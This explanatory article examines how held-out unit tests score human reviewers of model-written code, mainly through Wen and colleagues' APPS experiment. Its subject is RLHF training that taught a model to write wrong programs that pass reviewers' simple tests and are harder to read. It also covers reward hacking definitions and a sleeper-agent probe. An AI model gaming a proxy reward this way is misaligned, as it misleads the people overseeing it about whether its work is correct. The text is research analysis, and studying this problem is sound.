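# Held-out unit tests as ground truth for human review of model-written code

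## How hidden tests score a human reviewer

People often have only a few minutes to decide whether a program written by a language model works. A small group of experiments measures how well they do this. A reviewer looks at a program and calls it correct or wrong. The experimenters then run the program against tests that neither the reviewer nor the model has seen, and use the results to score the reviewer's judgment.

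Developers train many models on human approval, so if people approve wrong programs, training can teach a model to write more of the kind that people wrongly approve. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the main experiment of this sort in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, and found that training raised approval a good deal but hardly changed correctness.

### Visible and held-out tests

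A unit test checks one small piece of a program. It runs the piece on a chosen input and compares the output with an answer known to be right, so nobody has to read the code.

One example is the programming contest problem *Cinema Line*, in which a clerk sells 25-rouble tickets to a queue of people, each holding a single note of 25, 50 or 100 roubles. The clerk starts with no money and serves them in order. The program receives the list of notes and must answer "yes" if the clerk can give everyone the right change, and "no" otherwise. In one unit test, the input is "25 100" and the correct answer is "no", because the second customer needs 75 roubles back and the clerk has only 25.

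A correct program keeps count of the 25s and 50s in the till. A customer with a 50 gets a 25 back. A customer with a 100 gets a 50 and a 25 if the clerk has them, and otherwise three 25s. The clerk uses the 50 first because it can only be given as change for a 100. If the clerk ever lacks the right notes, the answer is no.

An incorrect program, invented here for illustration, tracks only the total amount of money in the till. It outputs "no" only when that total is less than the change due.

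| Queue | Right answer | Answer of the total-only program |
|---|---|---|
| 25 25 50 50 | yes | yes |
| 25 100 | no | no |
| 50 50 25 25 | no | no |
| 25 50 50 | no | **yes** |

In the last queue, the clerk takes a 25 from the first customer and hands it to the second as change. That leaves one 50 in the till. The third customer needs 25 back, and the till holds enough money, but the clerk has no 25 to give.

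This mistake is easy to miss. Of the 120 possible queues of one to four people, the total-only program gets four wrong, namely "25 50 50" and the same queue with any fourth customer added. Someone who tried three of the 120 at random would catch the error about one time in ten. People don't pick tests at random, though, and a tester who thought about which notes the clerk holds would find a failing queue quickly. *Vasya*, a version of the same problem on the practice site Codewars, includes a failing queue in its examples, "25 25 50 50 100". When the last customer arrives, the clerk has 100 in the till and owes 75 in change, but can't make 75 from two 50s.

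Longer queues are more likely to reveal the program's error. Every sale adds exactly 25 to the till, so the total depends only on how many people the clerk has served. The program therefore outputs "no" only if the first customer lacks a 25 or one of the first three pays with a 100. Otherwise it outputs "yes", whatever later customers pay with. *Cinema Line* allows queues of up to 100,000 people, and a few long ones with too many large notes would make the program fail the tests. A reviewer is unlikely to work through such a queue by hand.

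Programming contests have long kept most of their tests secret. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes the routine. Contestants can try their programs on one or more example tests in the problem statement. They then submit to a server, which runs the program on a much larger hidden set. They learn whether it passed every test, but not necessarily why it failed.

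The tests are hidden from the model so that it cannot write a program that works only on them. A model that could see the first three queues in the table could write a program that recognises those three lists and returns "yes", "no", "no" without any arithmetic. That program would pass every visible test but be useless. It would fail a held-out test on any other queue unless it happened to return the right answer. In a study of human judgement, the experimenters must also hide the tests from the reviewer, who could otherwise run them and copy down the result. Reviewers may still write their own tests while they judge, but these are part of the judgement being studied and are not used to mark it.

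The held-out tests give each program a gold label of "correct" or "wrong", with no partial credit. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the problem set that Wen and colleagues used, reports two scores: the average share of tests that a model's programs pass, and a "strict accuracy" that counts only programs that pass every test. On the four queues above, the total-only program scores 75% on the first measure and zero on the second. Wen and colleagues follow the strict rule.

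### Why programs and not essays

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that judging machine-written text well usually takes human feedback, which costs time and money, whereas test cases provide a "gold-standard metric" for code. Their collection, APPS, has 10,000 problems and 131,777 tests. The half set aside for evaluation averages about 21 tests per problem. Once people have written the tests, a computer can mark any number of new programs without supervision.

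An older shortcut compared the text of a program with the text of a model answer, using scores such as BLEU, which counts overlapping runs of words. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) object that a vast number of different programs do the same job, and a text comparison cannot credit them all. They also found that programs that behaved differently from the model answer often got higher BLEU scores than programs that behaved identically. In the ticket problem, for example, the total-only program could share nearly every line with a correct solution, while another programmer's correct solution might share hardly any. Chen and colleagues add that working programmers already judge code by tests, since teams usually accept new code only if it passes them.

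Researchers use tests to rank models because running them takes little effort. In studies of human reviewers, it matters more that the results don't depend on another reader's judgment. If a second person supplied the gold labels, a program whose layout fooled the reviewer might well fool that person too, and the mistake would never show up in the data. Tidy variable names and reassuring comments don't affect whether a program passes a test. Hendrycks and colleagues print a program by GPT-2, an early language model, that looks plausible at first glance but passes none of its tests.

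The independence has limits, because people write the tests too. According to Wen and colleagues, the people who wrote the APPS tests had no time limit. The score therefore compares a hurried reviewer with people who had more time and whose tests a machine can rerun. Wen and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on reading comprehension, where the gold label came from three to five people answering without a time limit. The programming labels are more independent, since the test-writers never had to read the program in dispute. But the total-only program would pass a suite that had no queue like "25 50 50" and be labeled correct, and Li and colleagues found that such gaps were common in the benchmarks of the time.

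### Three rates

Once every program has both a gold label and a reviewer's verdict, the experimenters can count.

The **approval rate** is the share of all programs that reviewers call correct. It requires no tests, and a developer who only collects user ratings sees this rate.

The **evaluation error rate** is the share of all programs on which the reviewer's verdict differs from the gold label, in either direction.

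The **reviewer false positive rate** looks only at programs with the gold label "wrong" and gives the share of them that reviewers call correct. (Papers on test suites also use "false positive" for a wrong program that slips past the tests. That is an error by the suite and has nothing to do with the reviewer.)

Reviewers are often unsure, so an experiment needs a rule for turning their confidence into a verdict. Wen and colleagues asked reviewers how confident they were that the program was correct, with options of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. They counted anything above 50% as approval, so a reviewer who chose 50% because they couldn't tell was counted as rejecting the program.

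Suppose a model writes one program for each of 100 problems, then goes through training and writes another 100 for the same problems. Both times, it solves the same 40 problems and fails the same 60.

| | Initial model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 40 | 40 |
| Correct programs approved | 32 | 32 |
| Wrong programs | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong programs approved | 18 | 30 |
| **Approval rate** | (32 + 18) / 100 = 50% | (32 + 30) / 100 = 62% |
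| **Evaluation error rate** | (8 + 18) / 100 = 26% | (8 + 30) / 100 = 38% |
| **Reviewer false positive rate** | 18 / 60 = 30% | 30 / 60 = 50% |

Approval went up by 12 points and correctness stayed at 40%. All 12 newly approved programs are wrong ones.

A little algebra shows why the rates move together. Let $c$ be the share of programs that are correct, $t$ the share of correct programs that the reviewer approves, and $f$ the reviewer false positive rate. Then

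$$\text{approval} = ct + (1-c)f, \qquad \text{error} = c(1-t) + (1-c)f.$$

The term $(1-c)f$ appears in both approval and error. With $c$ and $t$ fixed at 0.4 and 0.8, a rise in $f$ from 0.3 to 0.5 adds $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$ to each. A developer would be pleased to see approval rise, but the whole increase comes from reviewers making more mistakes.

A developer cannot detect this from the approval rate alone. If the reviewer's habits had stayed the same ($t = 0.8$, $f = 0.3$) and the model had improved, an approval rate of 62% would imply $c = 0.64$, or 64 correct programs where there used to be 40. The gold labels distinguish that case from the one in the table.

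The error rate depends on the mix of programs as well as on the reviewer's skill. Someone who rejected all 100 programs without opening them would have an error rate of 40%, barely worse than the 38% of the reviewer who examined the trained model's work. Rejecting everything would also give a false positive rate of zero, so a low false positive rate doesn't prove skill either. The rates are informative when read together, and mostly for comparing results before and after training.

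The comparison also has to use the same problems before and after training. In the table, the 60 wrong programs are for the same 60 problems both times. In practice, a trained model may solve some problems it used to fail and fail some it used to solve, so its remaining wrong programs might be for problems that are harder to judge. Wen and colleagues therefore compute the false positive rate only on problems that both the initial and the trained model got wrong.

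### Correctness, approval and training reward

The training is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate some of a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then adjust the first model, over many rounds, towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. They use a reward model because people are too slow and expensive to rate every output during training. Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities: true correctness, which developers want; human approval, which they can collect; and the training reward, which the model is trained to raise. The training reward is a **proxy reward**, an imperfect score used in place of the real goal. It need not come from a reward model. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying how models learn to cheat, the proxy is whether a program passes the visible tests.

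When a proxy measure is optimized hard enough, it stops tracking what it was meant to measure, a problem often called Goodhart's law. Researchers use the term **reward hacking** when a system raises its score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. In a well-known case, an agent steering a boat in a racing game learned to circle and collect bonus items instead of following the course.

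Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea exact with a cleaning robot. Its owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, but the proxy pays only for the attic. A robot that cleans the attic alone scores 1 by the proxy, and a robot that cleans the other two rooms scores 0. The owner would rank them the other way, 1 against 2. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if such a reversal exists anywhere among the available policies (a policy is a rule for how the system acts). In symbols, with $J$ for the expected total reward, there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

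$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

A proxy can leave something out without making a reversal possible, as when it rewards the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen. But they prove that once the available policies include every one that acts partly at random, a pair of rewards is free of reversals only if one of them is constant. They acknowledge that this standard is very demanding, since a reversal can exist without training ever finding it.

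Visible tests are hackable in this sense. Suppose model A solves half of its problems properly and writes programs that crash on the rest, while model B answers every problem with something like the total-only ticket program. Visible tests that miss the flaw score A at 50% and B at 100%. The held-out tests also score A at 50%, but they score B at 0%.

Researchers define reward hacking differently. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) uses a broad definition, under which an agent hacks its reward if it exploits a shortcut that meets the formal requirements of a task but violates its purpose. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter one, which requires true reward to end up lower than it was under the starting policy. The worked table contains no reward hacking under the stricter definition, because correctness was 40% both before and after. The broad definition is probably more useful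 for studying reviewers, because the twelve additional wrong programs that passed review are a problem whether or not the number of correct ones fell.

Held-out tests also cannot show how a program came to be wrong. The total-only program and the program with three stored answers both pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, but only the first could plausibly be an honest mistake. *Countdown-Code* therefore does not treat this pattern as proof of hacking. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that holds out 30% of its test cases (at most ten), treats it only as a potential case of hacking.

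Comparing training reward, human approval and correctness can show whether a model is exploiting only the proxy reward or human reviewers as well. If the training reward rises but human approval does not, the model has found a weakness in the proxy that people notice, and they can discard the output. For example, Wen and colleagues cite a summarisation model that learned to score well on a word-overlap measure with barely readable summaries. If approval also rises but correctness does not change, the model is exploiting a weakness in the reviewers too, and developers' spot checks may not reveal it.

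## The APPS experiment: design and results

Wen and colleagues made this comparison on APPS with a small open model and ten reviewers, most of them students. They predicted that training would raise approval more than correctness, and that reviewers would make more mistakes on the trained model's programs, especially by approving wrong ones. They use the term "U-Sophistry", short for **unintended sophistry**, for when ordinary training makes a model better at convincing people that it is right without making it correspondingly better at the task. "Unintended" means that the developers did not set out to make a misleading model. The model itself need not intend anything.

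### A reward made of two easy tests

Wen and colleagues used Deepseek-Coder-7B, an openly available code-writing model with about seven billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on reference solutions to 2,148 APPS problems, which taught it to imitate working programs. This fine-tuned version is the initial model, the baseline for every comparison. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that makes rewarded outputs more likely in a series of small steps. PPO limits each step by "clipping", which means that once an update has moved an output's probability far enough from its old value, moving it further brings no gain (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

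A solution received the gold label "correct" if it passed all the APPS tests for its problem, 34 on average. Hendrycks and colleagues report an average of about 21 for the evaluation half of APPS, so the problems in this experiment probably had more tests than most.

Wen and colleagues did not have enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study to see how their reviewers judged programs. The reviewers relied heavily on simple unit tests. They wrote about 2.4 per program and avoided complex inputs such as large integers. Based on this behavior, Wen and colleagues gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise.

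They measured how easy a test was by sampling programs from the initial model and counting how many passed it. In a made-up sample of ten programs for the ticket problem, nine handle the queue "25 25 50 50" correctly, eight handle "25 100", and only three handle "25 50 50". The reward then depends on the first two queues, which most programs get right. The total-only program from the earlier example passes both and earns full reward, although it would fail on "25 50 50".

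This reward can be wrong in only one direction. The two easy tests belong to the full suite, so a program that passes the full suite always earns the reward. The mistakes are all wrong programs that earn it too. If $c$ is the share of programs that are correct and $g$ is the share of wrong programs that pass the two easy tests, then

$$\text{average reward} = c + (1-c)\,g.$$

Training can raise this average by getting the model to write more correct programs or more wrong programs that pass two easy tests. Both earn the same reward. On a hard problem, the second way is often easier to find, since the initial model already passes these two tests more often than any others in the suite.

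Wen and colleagues later checked how well the rule matched the reviewers' verdicts in the main study. They used the Pearson correlation, which is 0 when two measures are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly.

| Compared with a reviewer's verdict | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Another reviewer's verdict | 0.63 |
| Passing the two easiest tests | 0.59 |
| Gold label | 0.49 |

If every verdict were yes or no, and each measure gave a yes half the time, a correlation of 0.63 would mean agreement on about 82% of programs, 0.59 about 80%, and 0.49 about 75%. So the two-test rule predicted a hurried reviewer's verdict almost as well as a second reviewer did, and better than the program's actual correctness did.

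People influenced the programming reward only through the pilot study. After that, a computer calculated it without any human ratings, so "RLHF" describes this half of the work only loosely. Wen and colleagues point out that most RLHF pipelines also train against an automatic stand-in for people, but developers usually fit that stand-in to thousands of actual ratings. A reward model fitted that way can respond to the text of a program, including how clear it is, while the two-test rule responds only to the program's output. The experiment is therefore best read as a test of whether a model trained against a crude imitation of a reviewer also gets past real ones, and it is weaker evidence about what a learned reward model would do to code.

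### Ten reviewers and ten minutes

Wen and colleagues hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering. All had experience with Python, and some had taken part in competitive programming. Each judged ten programs for practice. The researchers then cut the group to ten by removing anyone who cheated, for instance by submitting answers that read like ChatGPT's, or was too careless, for instance by giving a program input in the wrong format and then calling the program wrong.

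This screening probably left reviewers who were more careful than typical paid annotators. But they were not professional engineers reviewing code they knew, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how reviewers' capability would affect the results.

A reviewer saw the problem statement and one program, and had ten minutes to reach a verdict. They could run the program on their own test inputs. The interface blocked copying so that nobody could paste the code into ChatGPT.

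To check a program on a new input, a reviewer has to know the correct output, and working it out can take a while. In one of the study's problems, each book on algorithms has a price and raises the reader's understanding of each algorithm by a given amount. The program must find the cheapest set of books that brings every algorithm up to a target level. A reviewer who makes up an input with eight books has to search 256 possible sets by hand for the cheapest one that meets the targets. With two books, there are only four sets to check. This is probably one reason reviewers kept to small inputs.

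On the five-step confidence scale, 0% and 25% meant "wrong" with 100% and 75% confidence. Reviewers' pay depended on their answer and on the gold label:

| Answer | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Average pay with a 50% chance of being right | Average pay with a 75% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 | $5.00 | $7.00 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 | $3.00 | $3.50 |
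| Unsure | $2 | $2 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

Wen and colleagues say this payment scheme is not a "proper scoring rule", under which people earn most, on average, by reporting their true confidence. They wanted to discourage reviewers from choosing "unsure", and they warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities.

The last two columns show how strong the distortion is. If a reviewer has probability $p$ of being right, claiming full confidence pays $1 + 8p$ dollars on average and claiming 75% pays $2 + 2p$, so full confidence pays more whenever $p$ is above one sixth. A reviewer who picks the more likely of two verdicts is right at least half the time, so someone who cared only about money would claim full confidence about every program, even when guessing.

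The payment scheme affects the main comparison less, because it paid the same for "correct" as for "wrong" and applied equally to both models' programs. It may have raised approval somewhat for both models, since "unsure" counts as a rejection and some reviewers who avoided that answer will have guessed "correct" instead.

The researchers assigned problems to reviewers at random and did not tell them which model had written a program. No reviewer saw the same problem twice, because having already worked through a problem would make the next program for it easier to judge. Different reviewers therefore judged the initial model's program and the trained model's program for each problem.

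The sample contained 250 problems. On 50 of them, one model's program was right and the other's was wrong. On the other 200, the two programs had the same gold label, and the researchers balanced problems that both models solved with problems that both failed. This balancing gave them many pairs of wrong programs for the same problem, which they needed to see whether the wrong programs themselves had become more convincing. Because the sample's mix differed from that of the full set of problems, they reweighted the verdicts.

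Wen and colleagues reweighted correctness, approval and the evaluation error rate to match the original mix of problems. Suppose, again with invented counts, that out of 1,000 problems both models solve 250, both fail 550, and only one solves the remaining 200. A sample of 100, 100 and 50 problems from these three groups contains too large a share that both models solved. Each sampled problem represents 2.5 problems in the first group, 5.5 in the second and 4 in the third. Multiplying each verdict by that number corrects the imbalance.

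### More approval, more mistakes

After training, the approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely rose. Reviewers' verdicts got worse:

| | Initial model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation error rate | 31.3% | 45.7% | +14.4 points |
| Reviewer false positive rate | 29.6% | 47.9% | +18.3 points |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds | +18 seconds |

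In their abstract, Wen and colleagues report an 18.3% increase in false positives, but the figure is in percentage points. The share of wrong programs that reviewers accepted rose from about three in ten to nearly five in ten, a relative increase of about 62%.

The approval and error figures also make it possible to work out what happened to correct programs. Let $t$ again be the share of correct programs that reviewers approve. Subtracting the error rate from the approval rate cancels the term for approved wrong programs:

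$$\text{approval} - \text{error} = ct - c(1-t) = c(2t-1).$$

Approval rose by 14.3 points and error by 14.4, so the difference between them changed by a tenth of a point. Since $c$ hardly changed, $t$ cannot have changed much either. Reviewers approved correct programs about as often as before, and nearly all the additional approvals went to wrong programs. This is close to the invented example of 100 problems, where every additional approval was a mistake.

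An error rate of 45.7% is very high for a question with two possible answers, since tossing a coin would give 50%. A fairer comparison depends on how many of the programs were correct. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll ran the released version of the initial model on APPS for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which disputes whether the training set-up was realistic. The model solved 35% of the problems, which they describe as similar to the initial model in the original experiment.

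If about 35% of programs are correct, a person who rejects every program without looking at it has an error rate of about 35%. The reviewers did slightly better than this on the initial model's programs but clearly worse on the trained model's, even after spending nine minutes on each. This comparison shows that review gave little protection once the model had changed. Rejecting everything would still be useless to a developer, because it never finds a working program.

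Wen and colleagues found that the additional approvals of wrong programs mostly came with 75% confidence, not 100%. They suggest that the reviewers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to declare any program free of bugs. Under the payment scheme, reviewers who answered "75%" gave up money, on average, to express doubt. Their confidence answers therefore probably contain some information, though nobody should treat them as probabilities. A developer who counted only fully confident approvals would have seen a smaller false improvement.

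Wen and colleagues also considered whether reviewers had simply put less effort into the trained model's programs, but found no sign of it. Reviewers spent 18 seconds longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests. The tests were also more varied, as measured by the number of edits needed to turn one into another.

The time limit makes the time figures less informative, however. Reviewers spent an average of 540 seconds out of a possible 600, so the average had little room to rise, and anyone who wanted another five minutes for the trained model's programs could not have taken them. The figures rule out laziness fairly well, but they don't show whether reviewers would have caught the errors with more time, and many real code reviews have no ten-minute limit.

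### A control with the full test suite

Wen and colleagues trained the model again with a different reward to test whether reinforcement learning makes programs harder to judge regardless of the reward. This time a program received a reward of 1 only if it passed all the APPS tests for its problem. Reviewers then judged the new programs on 160 problems, a random subset of the original 250.

Correctness rose. Approval rose slightly at most, and the reviewer false positive rate rose much less than it had under the two-test reward. Reviewers also became more confident and better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

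Correctness rose in the control, where the reward required it, so neither a poor PPO setup nor a limit on what a model of this size could learn from the problems explains why correctness stayed flat in the main experiment. Reviewers were also misled far less often in the control, so the choice of reward must account for much of the effect.

Wen and colleagues also conclude that the two-test reward led the model to exploit human weaknesses. The control supports this less directly, because the two-test reward was both less accurate than the full-suite reward and built to resemble what reviewers do. Training a model on two randomly chosen tests, or on the two hardest, would have helped separate these explanations. If its wrong programs had fooled reviewers just as often, any weak set of tests would have been enough to cause the problem, whereas a lower rate would have shown that the resemblance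 mattered. Without that comparison, the safest conclusion is that training on a few easy tests made wrong programs more convincing and training on the full suite mostly didn't.

Human approval rose much more for the model trained with the two-test reward, but correctness rose more for the model trained with the full-suite reward. A developer who chose between them by the rise in approval would have picked the model that was worse at writing correct code.

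### How much ten reviewers can establish

Nine of the ten reviewers had a higher error rate on the trained model's programs than on the initial model's. Wen and colleagues tested the change with a paired t-test, which uses each reviewer's change in error rate to calculate how often an average change this large would occur by chance if training the model had no effect on reviewers' error rates in general. The result was $p = 0.049$, or about one time in twenty, just below the conventional 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance.

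The p-value allows a rough estimate of the uncertainty. If the average change across reviewers was close to the overall 14.4 points and the test was two-sided, a p-value of 0.049 with ten reviewers implies a standard error of about 6.3 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from just above zero to about 29 points, roughly twice the estimated effect.

The same calculation implies that individual changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. Some of this variation is probably due to chance. Assuming each program received one verdict, each reviewer judged about 25 programs from each model, and the two sets came from different problems. With so few programs, a reviewer's error rate could easily shift by 14 points between the sets even if both models' programs were equally hard to judge.

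A simpler test uses only the direction of each change. If every reviewer were equally likely to get better or worse, at least nine of ten would get worse about 1% of the time, and a split that lopsided in either direction would occur about 2% of the time. This is somewhat stronger evidence than the t-test gives. The two results are consistent if most reviewers got worse but by very different amounts.

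The rise in the false positive rate can also be checked by counting programs instead of people. If both models failed half of the 200 problems with matching labels, the rates of 29.6% and 47.9% each come from about 100 wrong programs. Treating those verdicts as independent gives the 18.3-point rise a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 32 points. That interval stays further from zero, but it is too narrow because only ten people gave the verdicts. If two of them were unusually easy to fool and judged many of the trained model's programs, this calculation would count each of their mistakes as independent evidence.

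These calculations leave out two other sources of uncertainty. First, the main comparison involves only one initial model and one trained model. Reinforcement learning can produce different results with different random seeds, so a second run might have produced programs that were easier or harder to judge. Adding reviewers would not reduce this uncertainty. Second, Wen and colleagues mention in a footnote that they had earlier focused on a different set of questions and reweighted the data afterwards, so they seem to have settled part of the analysis after the study began. With a p-value of 0.049, small changes in the analysis could move the result above the usual 0.05 threshold, though neither point is a reason to expect the effect to disappear.

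In the question-answering half of the study, 35 reviewers had three minutes to judge answers about long passages. The same pattern appeared with both reward models tested. False positives rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other, and the rise in error rate had a p-value of 0.003 in both cases. These results are statistically stronger, but they come from a different task and a training set-up that Chandna and colleagues criticise more severely.

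On its own, the programming experiment gives fairly good evidence that reviewers got worse, but poor evidence for the figure of 18.3 points. The agreement between nine of the ten reviewers, the rise in false positives on matched problems and the much smaller effect in the control all support the conclusion that reviewers got worse. Researchers would need about 40 reviewers to halve the width of the interval for reviewers' error rates. They wouldn't have to train a new model, because Wen (2024) released the trained one in *MisleadLM-code*.

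### Unintended and intended sophistry

Earlier researchers usually studied models that they had made misleading on purpose, by instructing them to deceive people, fine-tuning them on malicious behaviour, or designing a reward that was easy to cheat. Wen and colleagues call the result intended sophistry, or "I-Sophistry". Researchers study such models hoping the findings will carry over to models that become misleading by accident.

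Wen and colleagues tested a method for detecting wrong programs. Researchers at Anthropic had developed it on a "sleeper agent", a model they fine-tuned to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared in its input. The method uses a probe, a simple classifier that works from a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). To make the probe, the researchers recorded the model's activations for a "yes" and a "no" to the question of whether it was a helpful AI, then subtracted one set from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe scores a new program by how far the model's activations on that program lie along this direction.

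On the sleeper agent, the probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Wen and colleagues adapted the probe for their own trained model by adding a small neural network and trying many settings. They reported their best score, which was still little better than chance.

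"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" concludes that a detector that works on intended sophistry may fail on the unintended kind. The result supports this, but it does not show that the trained model hides its errors more skilfully than the sleeper agent. A sleeper agent has two distinct behaviours and a trigger that switches between them, so a probe may only need to detect the switch. A model trained on the two-test reward has no obvious switch to detect. It may produce correct and incorrect programs in the same way, with nothing in its activations to mark the incorrect ones.

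## How wrong programs got past the reviewers

Reviewers in the APPS experiment submitted a written reason with each verdict, along with the tests they had tried. Wen and colleagues used these records to work out why reviewers had approved so many of the trained model's wrong programs. They found that the programs passed the tests reviewers wrote, were harder to read, and contained fewer of the obvious slips reviewers looked for first. They support only the readability claim with measurements across many programs. For the other two, they describe what they typically saw and print examples.

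### Passing the reviewers' own tests

Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests that a reviewer wrote, while those from the initial model typically failed the first test. The trained model had never seen the reviewers' tests, but Wen and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to "predict and hack" them.

Part of this contrast comes from how people test. One failure is enough to reject a program, so reviewers have more reason to write another test when a program keeps passing than after it fails. The slight rise in the number of tests per program after training may therefore reflect fewer early failures rather than extra effort.

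Four of the printed cases come with pass rates on the held-out tests. Both programs in each pair were wrong.

| Case | Initial model's pass rate | Trained model's pass rate | What happened in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array sums | 58.3% | 26.8% | The trained model's program passed every reviewer-written test |
| A | 0% | 26.8% | The initial model's program failed the first test; the trained model's passed four |
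| B | 34.2% | 44.7% | The initial model's program failed the first test; the trained model's passed three, including that one |
| C | 58.1% | 32.6% | Reviewers saw by reading that the initial model's program missed a condition; the trained model's passed three tests |

In case A the reviewer was 100% confident that the trained model's program was correct. The program passed all four of the reviewer's tests but only 26.8% of the held-out suite. If the four tests had been drawn at random from that suite, a program with this pass rate would have passed all of them about once in 200 tries. The reviewer's tests were evidently much easier than the typical held-out test, as the pilot study suggests.

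In the array-sum case and case C, the program that fooled the reviewer passed fewer held-out tests than the one the reviewer caught. But the array-sum pass rates, 26.8% and 58.3%, can both come from the same suite only if it has more than a hundred tests, because a pass rate is a whole number of tests divided by the size of the suite. Suites in this experiment averaged 34 tests, and case A has the same 26.8%, so one of the array-sum figures may be a copying error. The rates in case C would fit a suite of 43 tests.

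Wen and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their explanation, so the table can't show how often each pattern occurred. A count of the wrong programs from each model that failed the first reviewer-written test would be much more informative.

### Code that is harder to read

In the array-sum problem, a program reads a list of numbers and a series of queries, each giving two positions in the list, and prints 1 or 0 for each query. The initial model's program sorts the list and passes each pair of positions to a short helper function, `check`, which uses only the two numbers at those positions. The sum of a stretch of a list generally depends on more than its two ends, so a reviewer who reads `check` can find the error without running the program.

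The trained model's program has no helper functions. It does everything in nested loops and if-statements, and reviewers struggled to follow it. They wrote tests instead, and the program passed them all.

Wen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the wrong programs from both models, using two measures. One was the number of helper functions, as a sign of how well a program is divided into parts. The other was cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976 and which counts the independent paths through a piece of code. For ordinary code it equals one plus the number of points where execution can go either of two ways. The total-only ticket program from the first section has two such points:

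```python
total = 0
answer = "yes"
for note in queue:           # decision 1: is there another customer?
    if total < note - 25:    # decision 2: is the till short?
        answer = "no"
    total += 25
```

Its complexity is therefore 3. The same number comes from drawing the code as a graph. It has six blocks (the setup, the loop test, the if-test, the line that sets "no", the line that adds 25, and the end) with seven possible jumps between them, and the formula is

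$$\text{jumps} - \text{blocks} + 2 = 7 - 6 + 2 = 3.$$

A correct program must make six decisions, which gives it a complexity of 7. It checks whether there is another customer, whether the note is a 25, whether it is a 50, whether the clerk has a 25 to give as change for a 50, whether the clerk has a 50 and a 25 to give as change for a 100, and, if not, whether the clerk has three 25s. The correct program in this example is more complex than the wrong one, so high complexity is not evidence of a mistake. It matters here only because it may make a mistake harder to find.

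The wrong programs from the trained model had fewer helper functions and higher complexity than those from the initial model. These two results may overlap, because many tools measure complexity one function at a time, and splitting a program into functions lowers the average. For example, moving the code that gives change for a 100 into its own function would split the correct ticket program into two functions with complexities of 6 and 3, an average of 4.5, without changing the logic. If Wen and colleagues averaged over functions, some of the rise in complexity comes from the fall in helper functions.

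Complexity is also an imperfect measure of how hard people find code to read. *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026) notes that complexity formulas often leave out the reader's experience and familiarity with coding conventions. *From Human to Machine Refactoring* (2026) adds that readability scores do not necessarily match how well people understand a program.

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) checked two such measures against human judgment. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working bug fixes and chose the fix in each pair that was easier to review. The first measure was how much of the original code a fix changed. Where a majority preferred one fix, they chose the one that changed less 94.8% of the time. The other measure was cognitive complexity, which is related to cyclomatic complexity but also penalises nesting. Its agreement with the developers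 was only moderate, at 0.455 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Complexity is probably some indication of how hard the APPS programs were to review, but not enough to replace asking the reviewers.

Wen and colleagues argue that poor readability pushed reviewers from reading to testing, where the trained model's programs did well. Reviewers' explanations in the array-sum case and case C support this. But the evidence across all programs is correlational, since nobody varied readability while holding everything else fixed. The trained model's programs were harder to read and better at passing simple tests, and either could have raised approval without the other. An experiment could separate the two effects by taking one wrong program that is hard to read, rewriting it with clear helper functions but identical behavior, and giving the two versions to different reviewers. If reviewers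 approved the original more often, poor readability would be part of the cause.

It is also unclear why training made the code more complex. The two-test reward did not measure clarity, so training may have moved the model away from the style of the human solutions it had first learned to imitate. A 384-token limit on program length may also have made the code denser.

### Fewer slips to spot at a glance

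Reviewers often began by scanning for code that might fail on an edge case, such as the first or last item in a list. A common example is an index that runs past the end of the list. In one of the printed cases, reviewers rejected the initial model's program because it used `l[ind+1]`, which does this when `ind` is the last position. The trained model's incorrect program for the same problem had no such expression. It passed two tests written by reviewers, and they accepted it.

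The ticket queue is another of these cases. The initial model's program goes through the customers in order. When someone pays with a 50, it checks whether the previous customer paid with a 25. When someone pays with a 100, it checks whether the previous two customers both paid with a 25, using the line `if b[i-1] == 25 and b[i-2] == 25`. For customers at the front of the queue, positions `i-1` and `i-2` can fall before the start of the list. Reviewers noticed this line and rejected the program.

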